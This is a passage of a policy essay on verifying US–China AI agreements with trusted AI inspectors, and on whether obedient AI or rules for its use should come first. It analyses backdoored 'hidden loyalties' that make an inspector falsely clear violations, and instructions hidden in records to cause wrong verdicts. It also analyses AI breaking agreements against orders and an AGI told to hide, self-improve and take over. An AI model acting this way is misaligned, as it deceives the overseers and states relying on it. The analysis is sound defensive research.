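Inspectors could also start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if a state let them in. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to make large training runs impractical without looking at any code. Engineers would arrange the chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group but a limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second between groups. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group answering users' questions with Llama 3.1, a large model Meta released in 2024, would need only about 85 kilobytes a second, because it just passes text in and out.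 Training the same model across many groups would ordinarily take about 131 gigabytes a second, some 1.5 million times as much, because the groups have to keep exchanging corrections to all of its parameters. Scher and Thiergart allow for newer methods that need only a ten-thousandth of this, but the resulting 13 megabytes a second is still about a hundred times the limit, so the training would take about a hundred times as long.

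An inspector could verify this by looking at the cables. But loading the model at that speed would take about 75 days, so the groups would occasionally need a fast connection, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody misused it. Better ways of training across distant computers would also weaken the limit.

More recent proposals address parts of this problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how to track all AI chips above an agreed quantity, but leaves out consumer chips and objections based on sovereignty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chips to the ingredients of chemical weapons, which international inspectors already monitor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data entering or leaving a group of AI computers, but does not try to find hidden ones. States could therefore count declared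 chips and question staff today, but they could not yet be confident about what a large data centre was computing.

### An inspector that can only answer yes or no

A trusted AI might examine the secret material without passing it on. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) starts with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without saying how much they have. Cryptography can solve this problem, but it is far too slow for tasks that require reading and judgement. According to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026), one cryptographic method takes about five minutes to produce each word or part of a word, even with a small language model.

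Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, propose using an AI model as the trusted third party. In an agreement between two states, it could work like this:

1. Both states agree on a model, the exact question it will answer, the kinds of data it may read, and the answers it may give. The question might be whether any training run exceeded the agreed limit, with "yes" and "no" as the only possible answers.
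2. Both check that the machine contains this model and these instructions and nothing else.
3. The inspected state loads its training records in encrypted form, and the machine decrypts them inside.
4. The model reads the records and answers. A separate filter blocks anything except "yes" or "no".
5. The machine erases everything it has read.

Shumailov and colleagues give a similar example in which a regulator checks whether a company stores customers' data safely. The company doesn't have to show its code to the regulator, who learns only whether there is a violation.

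A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but a rival who could keep choosing new limits to ask about could pick out one value from about a million with 20 questions. The states therefore have to agree on the number of questions as well as the wording. They also need a way to verify that the records are genuine, because the model can't detect a training run that appears in none of them. An AI inspector would supplement chip counts and cable taps but could not replace them.

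### What the machine has to guarantee

The model must retain no information between inspections. Data must enter and leave only by the agreed routes, and both sides must be able to verify this. The model must also be trustworthy and able to do the task.

Shumailov and colleagues imagine building an openly published model directly into a chip. Each side could X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints. The chip would use memory that engineers can reliably erase, and it would sit in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Restarting the chip would clear anything left over.

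A more practical version uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer that other software can't read or change. The verifying party sends it a new random number. The hardware computes a short code from the program it is running and signs both the code and the number with a secret key. A valid signature on the expected code shows that the expected program is running on genuine hardware, and the random number shows that the response isn't a copy of an earlier one.

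Duddu and He built a working version with three small open models. When attackers tried to extract secrets from a document, two of the unprotected models revealed them every time and the third 57% of the time. Extra training and a monitor that rephrased suspicious answers reduced the rate to about 1%. The protected models scored up to 5.3 percentage points lower on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Proving what the hardware was doing added no more than 0.13% to the running time in this task.

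These results make the basic idea look workable, but a treaty inspector faces harder problems. Duddu and He's attackers wanted to extract secrets, whereas a cheating state would want to cause a wrong verdict, perhaps by hiding instructions to the model in its own records. Everyone in their system also has to trust the chip maker, and China might not accept an American one. Duddu and He do not try to prevent *side-channel attacks*, which recover secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Shumailov and colleagues add that two of Nvidia's AI chips, the H100 and H200, did not keep data in memory confidential or reliably clear it, so operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off between uses.

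If the AI model used for inspections is open, both sides can examine it, but a state with its own copy can also practise deceiving it for months before the inspection. If the model is secret, at least one side has to trust it without being able to examine it.

### How often the inspector has to be right

Suppose a state gets a payoff of 3 from keeping an agreement, 5 from cheating undetected, and 0 from cheating if caught. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 5(1 − *d*) on average. This is more than 3 only if *d* is below 40%, so even an inspector that misses half of all violations makes cheating worth less than keeping the agreement.

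False alarms raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If an honest state has a chance *f* of being falsely accused, and the accusation also leaves it with 0, its expected payoff is only 3(1 − *f*). Cheating is then the better choice whenever *d* is below 0.4 + 0.6*f*.

| Chance of a false alarm | Detection needed to deter cheating |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 20% | 52% |
| 50% | 70% |

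A state may also refuse to sign if false alarms are too likely. If an open race is worth 2 to it, an agreement is worth less than that when the chance of a false alarm is above one in three.

Early evidence showed poor accuracy. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to check whether colourings of a network followed a simple rule. It accepted only 14% of the correct ones. An inspector with this error rate would wrongly accuse most honest states. The model did better when it wrote a program to do the checking, and AI models have improved greatly since then. States would still need to measure an inspector's errors on the task they wanted it for.

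If an AI breaks an agreement against its government's orders, the effect is the same as a false alarm, because a government that tried to comply can be punished. If the AI has a 20% chance of doing this and inspectors notice half of all violations, an honest government has a 10% chance of being punished. Better intent alignment would make these violations less likely, so it would support an agreement even if all the inspectors were human.

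Even an accurate AI inspector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 5% of inspections involve a violation, and the inspector catches 90% of violations but also raises an alarm in 10% of inspections where there is none. In 1,000 inspections, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. People should therefore investigate an alarm more closely before anyone imposes a penalty.

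### Penalties that an AI carries out

Detection deters cheating only if a penalty follows. If a state expects inspectors to catch it 60% of the time, but thinks its rival won't punish it in half of those cases, it sees only a 30% chance of being punished, and cheating is worth the risk. The rival might well hesitate, since the obvious penalty is to restart a dangerous race.

An AI that applied the agreed penalty automatically would raise the chance back to 60%. For example, if both states used chips that need a new digital permit every month, the AI could stop issuing permits to a state that broke the rules. It could also make promises of reward more believable by releasing extra chips to each state that passed its inspections.

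It is hard to decide who should be able to stop an AI enforcer. If the punished state can, the threat is empty. If only its rival can, the rival may still hesitate to let the penalty go ahead, or may use the enforcer as a weapon. If nobody can, a false alarm could do serious damage that neither government could correct. That would be close to loss of control, except that both governments would have agreed to it. Where a verification tool can also impose penalties, Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action. This protects against mistakes and abuse but makes penalties less certain, and that certainty was part of the appeal of an AI enforcer. An AI enforcer seems better suited to small penalties that both sides can later reverse, such as a month without permits, than to permanent ones.

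Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI as capable as people could preserve an institution's goals in detail and pursue them for millions of years. If the major powers created such an institution to enforce an agreement and gave it the means to defend itself, later governments might be unable to abandon the agreement or fix a badly written rule in it.

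Shulman and Armstrong describe a less cooperative route. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone else. That would allow slower progress afterwards, but someone would first have to win a large part of the race.

### Whom the inspector obeys

States that distrust each other will not accept an inspector that obeys only one of them. In the design by Shumailov and colleagues, nobody gives the model new orders after both sides have agreed on the question. But somebody still has to run and repair the machine and eventually replace the model, and could interfere while doing any of these. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a neutral host that everyone trusts, which the United States and China might struggle to find.

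The model itself could also have a *hidden loyalty*, a secretly trained tendency to favour one side. It might inspect honestly until it found a particular 20-letter string in the records, and then always report that the state had kept the rules. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so testers could not find the right one by trying them all. Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has already checked the model for such *backdoors*, but do not show how to do this.

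A hidden loyalty in an AI inspector is much worse than ordinary mistakes. If the inspector catches 90% of violations, a state that doesn't know which ones it will miss still has to fear being caught. But a state that planted a backdoor in the inspector knows its own violations won't be detected, so good average test results would not deter it.

Scher and Thiergart propose that rivals jointly build an "evaluations bot", which could examine a model closely, and even run repeated experiments on it, where neither side would trust the other's staff to do so. Each side could watch the bot's training and repeat parts of it. However, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that work on such tools could expose sensitive information, and that backdoors would be easier to hide in some tools than in others. Ding found a similar problem with advanced nuclear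 locks, where the country receiving help might fear a hidden switch.

Alternatively, each state could build its own inspector, and both could examine the same records inside a sealed machine. Suppose each inspector catches 90% of violations and wrongly accuses 10% of honest states, and their mistakes are independent. If one accusation is enough, the pair catches 99% of violations but wrongly accuses 19% of honest states. If both must agree, the pair catches 81% and wrongly accuses 1%. Requiring agreement reduces false accusations, but it lets a state escape detection by rigging its own inspector to clear it every time. If one accusation is enough, the rival's inspector would still catch 90% of that state's violations, but the rival could rig its inspector to accuse an honest state. Human inspectors would have to settle such disputes, so the states would again have to let people see some of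 their secrets.

Solving alignment is not enough to produce a trusted inspector. A developer may have good reasons to trust its own model because it knows how it trained the model and has used it for years, but a rival would have to reach that conclusion without relying on anything the developer says. METR's reviewers found Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and a military rival would also have to consider that the developer might be trying to deceive it.

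The inspector's task makes this easier. A model that answers one fixed question, remembers nothing and has no internet connection can do much less harm than an agent that runs a company's computers. States might be able to check such a model well enough before anyone knows how to align AI in general. But they could not use it for every inspection, since examining an advanced AI system closely may require many open-ended experiments.

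### Whether inspectors would be ready in time

In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take one to four years to develop AI that could work on secret data and reveal only a harmless result. Duddu and He's system arrived within that period, but it works only for small models and simple tasks. Scher and Thiergart thought a government that prioritized verification could have minimal versions of many tools within months and stronger ones in a few years. They did not expect the tools to work against superintelligence.

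Gan's model of a pause between two countries shows why delay matters. A country that secretly restarts work at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, but one that restarts two years later needs under 6, because computing power has kept growing. If inspectors had a 7% chance each month of finding the secret work, their chance of finding it before the country caught up would fall from 58% to 34%, below the 40% needed to deter cheating in the example above.

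Cheaper inspection would help countries sustain a pause. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring lets them sustain it for about 32 months instead of about 19, while doubling the cost makes the pause impossible from the start. Even 32 months is little more than half of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project proposes for the United States and China in its Plan A. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes, so an inspector that kept those secrets might be worth more than his figures imply.

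States could begin with human inspectors, chip counts and cameras, and bring in AI inspectors once both sides were satisfied with the AI systems. Each state might learn something about the other's progress even from basic inspections, but it would not learn this from the incident channel agreed in September 2026.

Without such an early agreement, the race might speed up before AI inspectors were ready. A developer can go faster as soon as it trusts its own AI, but an AI inspector is useful only once the developer's rival trusts it too. Research that makes AI obedient could therefore remove developers' fear of losing control years before it produces a trusted inspector, unless researchers also work on ways to prove that obedience to a rival who expects to be cheated.

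## Whether controllable AI or rules for its use should come first

Whether controllable AI or rules for its use come first matters a great deal if developers can trust their own AI years before a rival can trust an AI inspector. Some writers want researchers to make AI obedient first, then use it to help settle everything else. Others want to decide whose values and which laws AI must respect before anyone has fully obedient AI. Recent proposals try to do both at the same time.

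### Obedience as a first step

Seth Herd, who works on alignment, argued in 2024 that the first AGIs will probably take orders, because the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of everyone else's. (*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking.) Obedience also seems easier to achieve than good values, and it gives people a chance to correct mistakes. If an obedient AI decided that eliminating humans was a good way to cure cancer, its operator could ask about the plan and cancel it, unless the AI was already strong enough to carry it out at once.

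But Herd feared that most people might die even if this worked. In his scenario, AI improves gradually, so the owner of the first AGI can't easily stop others from building their own. The owner could try to hack every rival project and then watch the world for new ones, but this might fail or start a nuclear war, and the owner might not dare. AGIs that can improve themselves therefore spread to more and more owners. Eventually one owner tells an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Whoever attacks first probably wins, so even peaceful owners have a reason to attack first.

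The risk of such an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each owner has a 0.5% chance a year of launching one, the chance of at least one attack in 20 years is about 26% with three owners and over 99% with 50.

Herd asked readers to prove him wrong. Some saw a contradiction, because if the first attacker wins, the first owner could have stopped everyone else. The reply was that such an attack might succeed but be so bloody that people would put it off until there were more owners and the fighting would be worse. Another reader doubted that attackers have so large an advantage outside biology. A third pointed out that every owner would have a superhuman adviser, which should warn them that a fight to the finish would be a disaster. That might restrain an owner who wants to avoid disaster, but not one who would accept enormous losses to rule whatever was left.

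Herd thought none of the suggestions were workable. He concluded that a handful of governments with obedient AI could coexist only for a while. He hoped that the first people to talk with an AI smarter than themselves would see the danger. They could then ban further AGI projects, share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept the ban, and use their AI to enforce it. Meanwhile, the AI would help them work out how to build a successor that had good values and was not under any individual's command. Herd also accepted that governments would eventually have to ban the open release of advanced models.

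Obedience is an intermediate step in this plan, which Herd does not claim is a great one. The plan relies on a few very powerful people to give up their power just when their AI has made it most valuable.

### Values first

Critics of this order want *societal alignment*, in which AI follows values that a society has chosen through democratic debate, with human institutions to settle conflicts. Their main claim is an inequality:

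P(catastrophe | intent-aligned AGI) ≫ P(catastrophe | societally aligned AGI).

An existential catastrophe is much more likely if AGI obeys its individual operators than if it follows society's values. These catastrophes include cases where an AI faithfully serves an operator whose aims conflict with everyone else's.

Even if the inequality is true, it doesn't settle which problem to work on first, because it compares two finished solutions and leaves out a world with neither. The critics therefore add that solving intent alignment first would raise the risk. People with obedient AGI would suddenly become more powerful, and their advantages would grow. They would then have a reason to obstruct societal alignment, because it would take away some of that power. The Pentagon's refusal to accept any restrictions on its use of Anthropic's models is a small sign that this worry is realistic.

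Herd replies that societal alignment is harder, and that people would have a much better chance of solving it with help from an obedient superintelligence. One of his readers suggested that an AI that really followed instructions could simply be told to do the right thing. But as the critics argue, that depends on whether the person in charge gives that instruction.

A stronger objection is that a model's good values may not last. Anyone with a copy of an openly released model can cheaply retrain it to obey its user instead. Societal alignment would therefore still need rules about who may hold advanced models.

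It also matters which society chooses the values. The United States and China could each build AI that followed its own country's institutions and still be rivals. Societal alignment could prevent a coup in Washington without making a war over Taiwan less likely.

### Protective technology before dangerous technology

Differential technology development means changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangers they reduce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier version, quoted in *Differential technological development*, was to slow down technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of low-emission technology, which limits climate change more the sooner it arrives.

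Sandbrink and colleagues name three kinds of protective technology: defensive, safety and substitute. A vaccine defends people against a virus, a coded lock makes a nuclear weapon safer, and a solar panel can replace a coal plant. They find that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and that doing so can help even after a harmful technology has spread widely.

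Intent alignment reduces the risk of losing control of AI, but it can increase the risk of misuse because it gives a dictator a more dependable tool. Its overall effect depends on how large each risk is and on what else is in place when alignment is solved, such as rules for AI's use.

Alignment research also varies in how much it adds to a model's usefulness. A test that reveals whether a model is deceiving its developer adds little. But a training method that keeps an agent working reliably for a month without supervision makes the agent both safer and much more useful, to criminals as well as companies. The principle favours funding tests first, along with tools that let a rival check a model. Ideally, the training method would arrive after there are limits on who can use it and for what.

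Researchers can't always separate work on controllable AI from work on rules for its use. For example, developers can also use a good test for deception to learn which training methods work, which helps them build reliable agents. Capable AI already exists, so a remedy for losing control of it would come late even if researchers hurried.

### Tests before release

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 combine alignment work with rules. In June, three months before he called for a slower pace, Amodei proposed that the United States regulate the most capable AI models much as it regulates aircraft. An approved outside body would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only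 because of these dangers, and there would be protection against political favouritism.

OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. Under that proposal, the outside evaluator could not block a release, so a company could receive a bad result and release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls this a sharp difference between the two proposals.

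A model with solved intent alignment might still fail the release tests for hacking and biological weapons. But the tests would do much less to stop a government from misusing its own AI, since the same government decides what to block. To address that, Amodei separately proposes that courts and legislatures oversee fully autonomous weapons, perhaps through a legal panel that can switch them off or by training the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. He would also ban their use inside the country. These rules address the critics' fear of obedient AI more directly than the release tests do, but they would need a government willing to limit itself.

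### A shared ceiling

The second proposal, Plan A from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the plan, explains how it would work. The United States and China would find an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They would set a ceiling on how capable any AI may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts.

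At that stage the plan does not assume that the AI is aligned, so it would keep the AI in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor it. The experts would then work on alignment, and governments would allow stronger AI only once they were confident in the results.

Plan A also lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, whereas Herd argues for very few owners. But Herd's owners can improve their AI in secret, while Plan A's companies work in data centres that their rivals can inspect. If inspection worked, 50 owners might be safer than three without it, and no single company or government could dominate the rest. If inspection failed, Plan A would have produced the large number of owners that Herd warns against.

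The ceiling limits risk compensation too, since neither country can use a better alignment method to go faster until both agree. The AI Futures Project has also suggested a rule based on outside assessors' estimates of risk, which would allow risk compensation if it capped only each company's total risk. Suppose the cap is 2%, and assessors attribute 1.5 percentage points of a company's risk to loss of control and 0.5 to misuse. If a new method removes the 1.5 points, the company can develop more capable AI until the risk from misuse alone reaches 2%, four times its earlier level. The company's total risk is then as high as it was before the new method. Separate limits for loss of control and misuse would prevent this.

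The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In one passage, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators approve it, while American regulators and outside assessors want a ban. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees. The critique argues that this is alarming because the deal would leave each country able to destroy much of the other's computing power. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would accept a better procedure, but that even muddling through with open research would improve on the present.

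The critique also warns that a government able to inspect almost every large data centre might read most of what people ask AI to do. The author answered that the plan would still work with much more privacy. Another participant in the discussion doubted that governments would choose the more private version once they could inspect everything.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says the people who wrote the plan give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The AI Futures Project argues that regulating American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy.

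### If a reliable method appeared in a year

Suppose an American company finds a reliable method of intent alignment at the end of 2027, and China is also able to use it.

If governments have made no new rules by then, the company learns of the method first and its government soon after. China gets it within months by stealing it, hiring someone who knows it, or finding it independently. The company gives its AI agents work it had kept from them, including more of its own research, and each government wants a version that obeys it alone. Herd's ban would have to begin at this point, and it would need an existing agreement on who may run AI that improves itself and a way to check compliance. The US–China incident channel would not help, because nothing has malfunctioned.

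If researchers have instead agreed to put society's values first, the company is supposed to hold the method back, or build it only into AI that refuses unlawful orders. This restrains the American government only if a law already requires such refusals, even of orders from the president, and lets a court check the models. China would need a similar law. Without one, its leaders could have fully obedient AI while the Americans waited, and Washington would probably drop the rule.

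Under Plan A, the company publishes the method, and both countries learn of it on the same day. Neither can use it to move ahead, because their shared ceiling is still in place, but they argue about how far the method justifies raising that ceiling. Release tests like Amodei's keep the public from getting obedient models that could help build a biological weapon. For this to work, the two governments would need to have the ceiling, the inspections and some way to settle the argument in place before the method is published.

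Equipment for monitoring data centres would take a year or two to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten. If governments started only when intent alignment was solved, they would be too late. The think tank IFP has recommended using the US dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify them. That work has to begin before anyone knows whether alignment research will succeed. Release tests could come sooner, since one country can adopt them without waiting for its rival.

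### Whether to publish the method

The case for giving the method to a rival is simplest when loss of control is the only risk. Suppose each of two states has a 10% chance of a disaster that would harm both, and the method cuts this to 0.5%. The chance of at least one disaster is about 10.5% if only one state has the method and about 1% if both do. A state that kept the method secret would protect its lead but remain exposed to its rival's mistakes.

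Under Plan A, companies would publish their alignment techniques and nearly everything else about how they train AI. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a researcher at METR, describes the standard as letting everyone see what any AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. Outsiders could then check whether a company had used the alignment techniques it published and whether it had trained a secret loyalty into its AI.

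The researcher's experience shows how much less outsiders learn now. When METR investigated AI companies for a report on loss of control, it had to justify each question in advance, and lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. A friend of the researcher compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

If companies published everything, they would lose valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Planned Obsolescence therefore expects a more limited system of outside audits. Companies also could not undo publication, and some readers of Plan A feared that people would use published techniques to make existing open models dangerously capable.

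A developer could publish the alignment method without its other research. Doing so might add little to ordinary crime, because anyone can already train a small model to follow instructions fairly well. It would matter far more for AI so capable that nobody dares to use it without the method, because every government or company with such a system would then have the confidence to use it.

Releasing the method on conditions seems a reasonable compromise, but the conditions may not last. An American government might offer it to China in return for inspections of Chinese data centres. Once China had the method, it could end the inspections and keep what it had learned. The condition would last longer if the method needed adjusting for each new model, because the Americans could then provide help one model at a time. But close technical help could expose secrets on both sides, as with advanced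 nuclear locks.

Amodei wants democracies to share AI chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, to make joining their coalition attractive. This would be a poor model for sharing alignment methods. Denying a rival chips reduces how much AI it can build, but a rival denied an alignment method may build just as much and control it less well. Withholding the method would slow a rival only if it were afraid to build AI it couldn't control, and there is little sign of such fear in the record of the US–China talks.

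### The cost of waiting

Delaying alignment research until good rules exist would leave the danger of losing control of AI in place. Wei Dai's argument favours redirecting researchers to neglected problems, which is milder than stopping their work. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short for human researchers to solve alignment by themselves, partly because a misaligned AI might hide its faults until it was too late. If he is right, researchers could not wait for the rules and then quickly catch up.

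A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much a delay would have to improve the chance of getting good rules. Suppose loss of control has a 4% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a finished method for controlling AI would cut this to 0.5%. Withholding it for two years would raise the chance of disaster in those years from about 1% to about 8%. Suppose also that without good rules, the misuse of obedient AI would add a 1% chance of disaster a year for 20 years, or about 18% in total. The delay would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of getting those rules by more than about 38 percentage points.

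The delay would be less risky if governments also slowed the development of more capable AI. If that lowered the yearly risk of losing control to 1.5%, the delay would have to raise the chance of good rules by only about 11 percentage points. But alignment research could continue during such a slowdown, and its results would be useful if the agreement collapsed. Plan A raises the concern that a race that resumed after years of chip production would be faster and more dangerous. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, replies that the danger also depends on how much people know about alignment when the race resumes.
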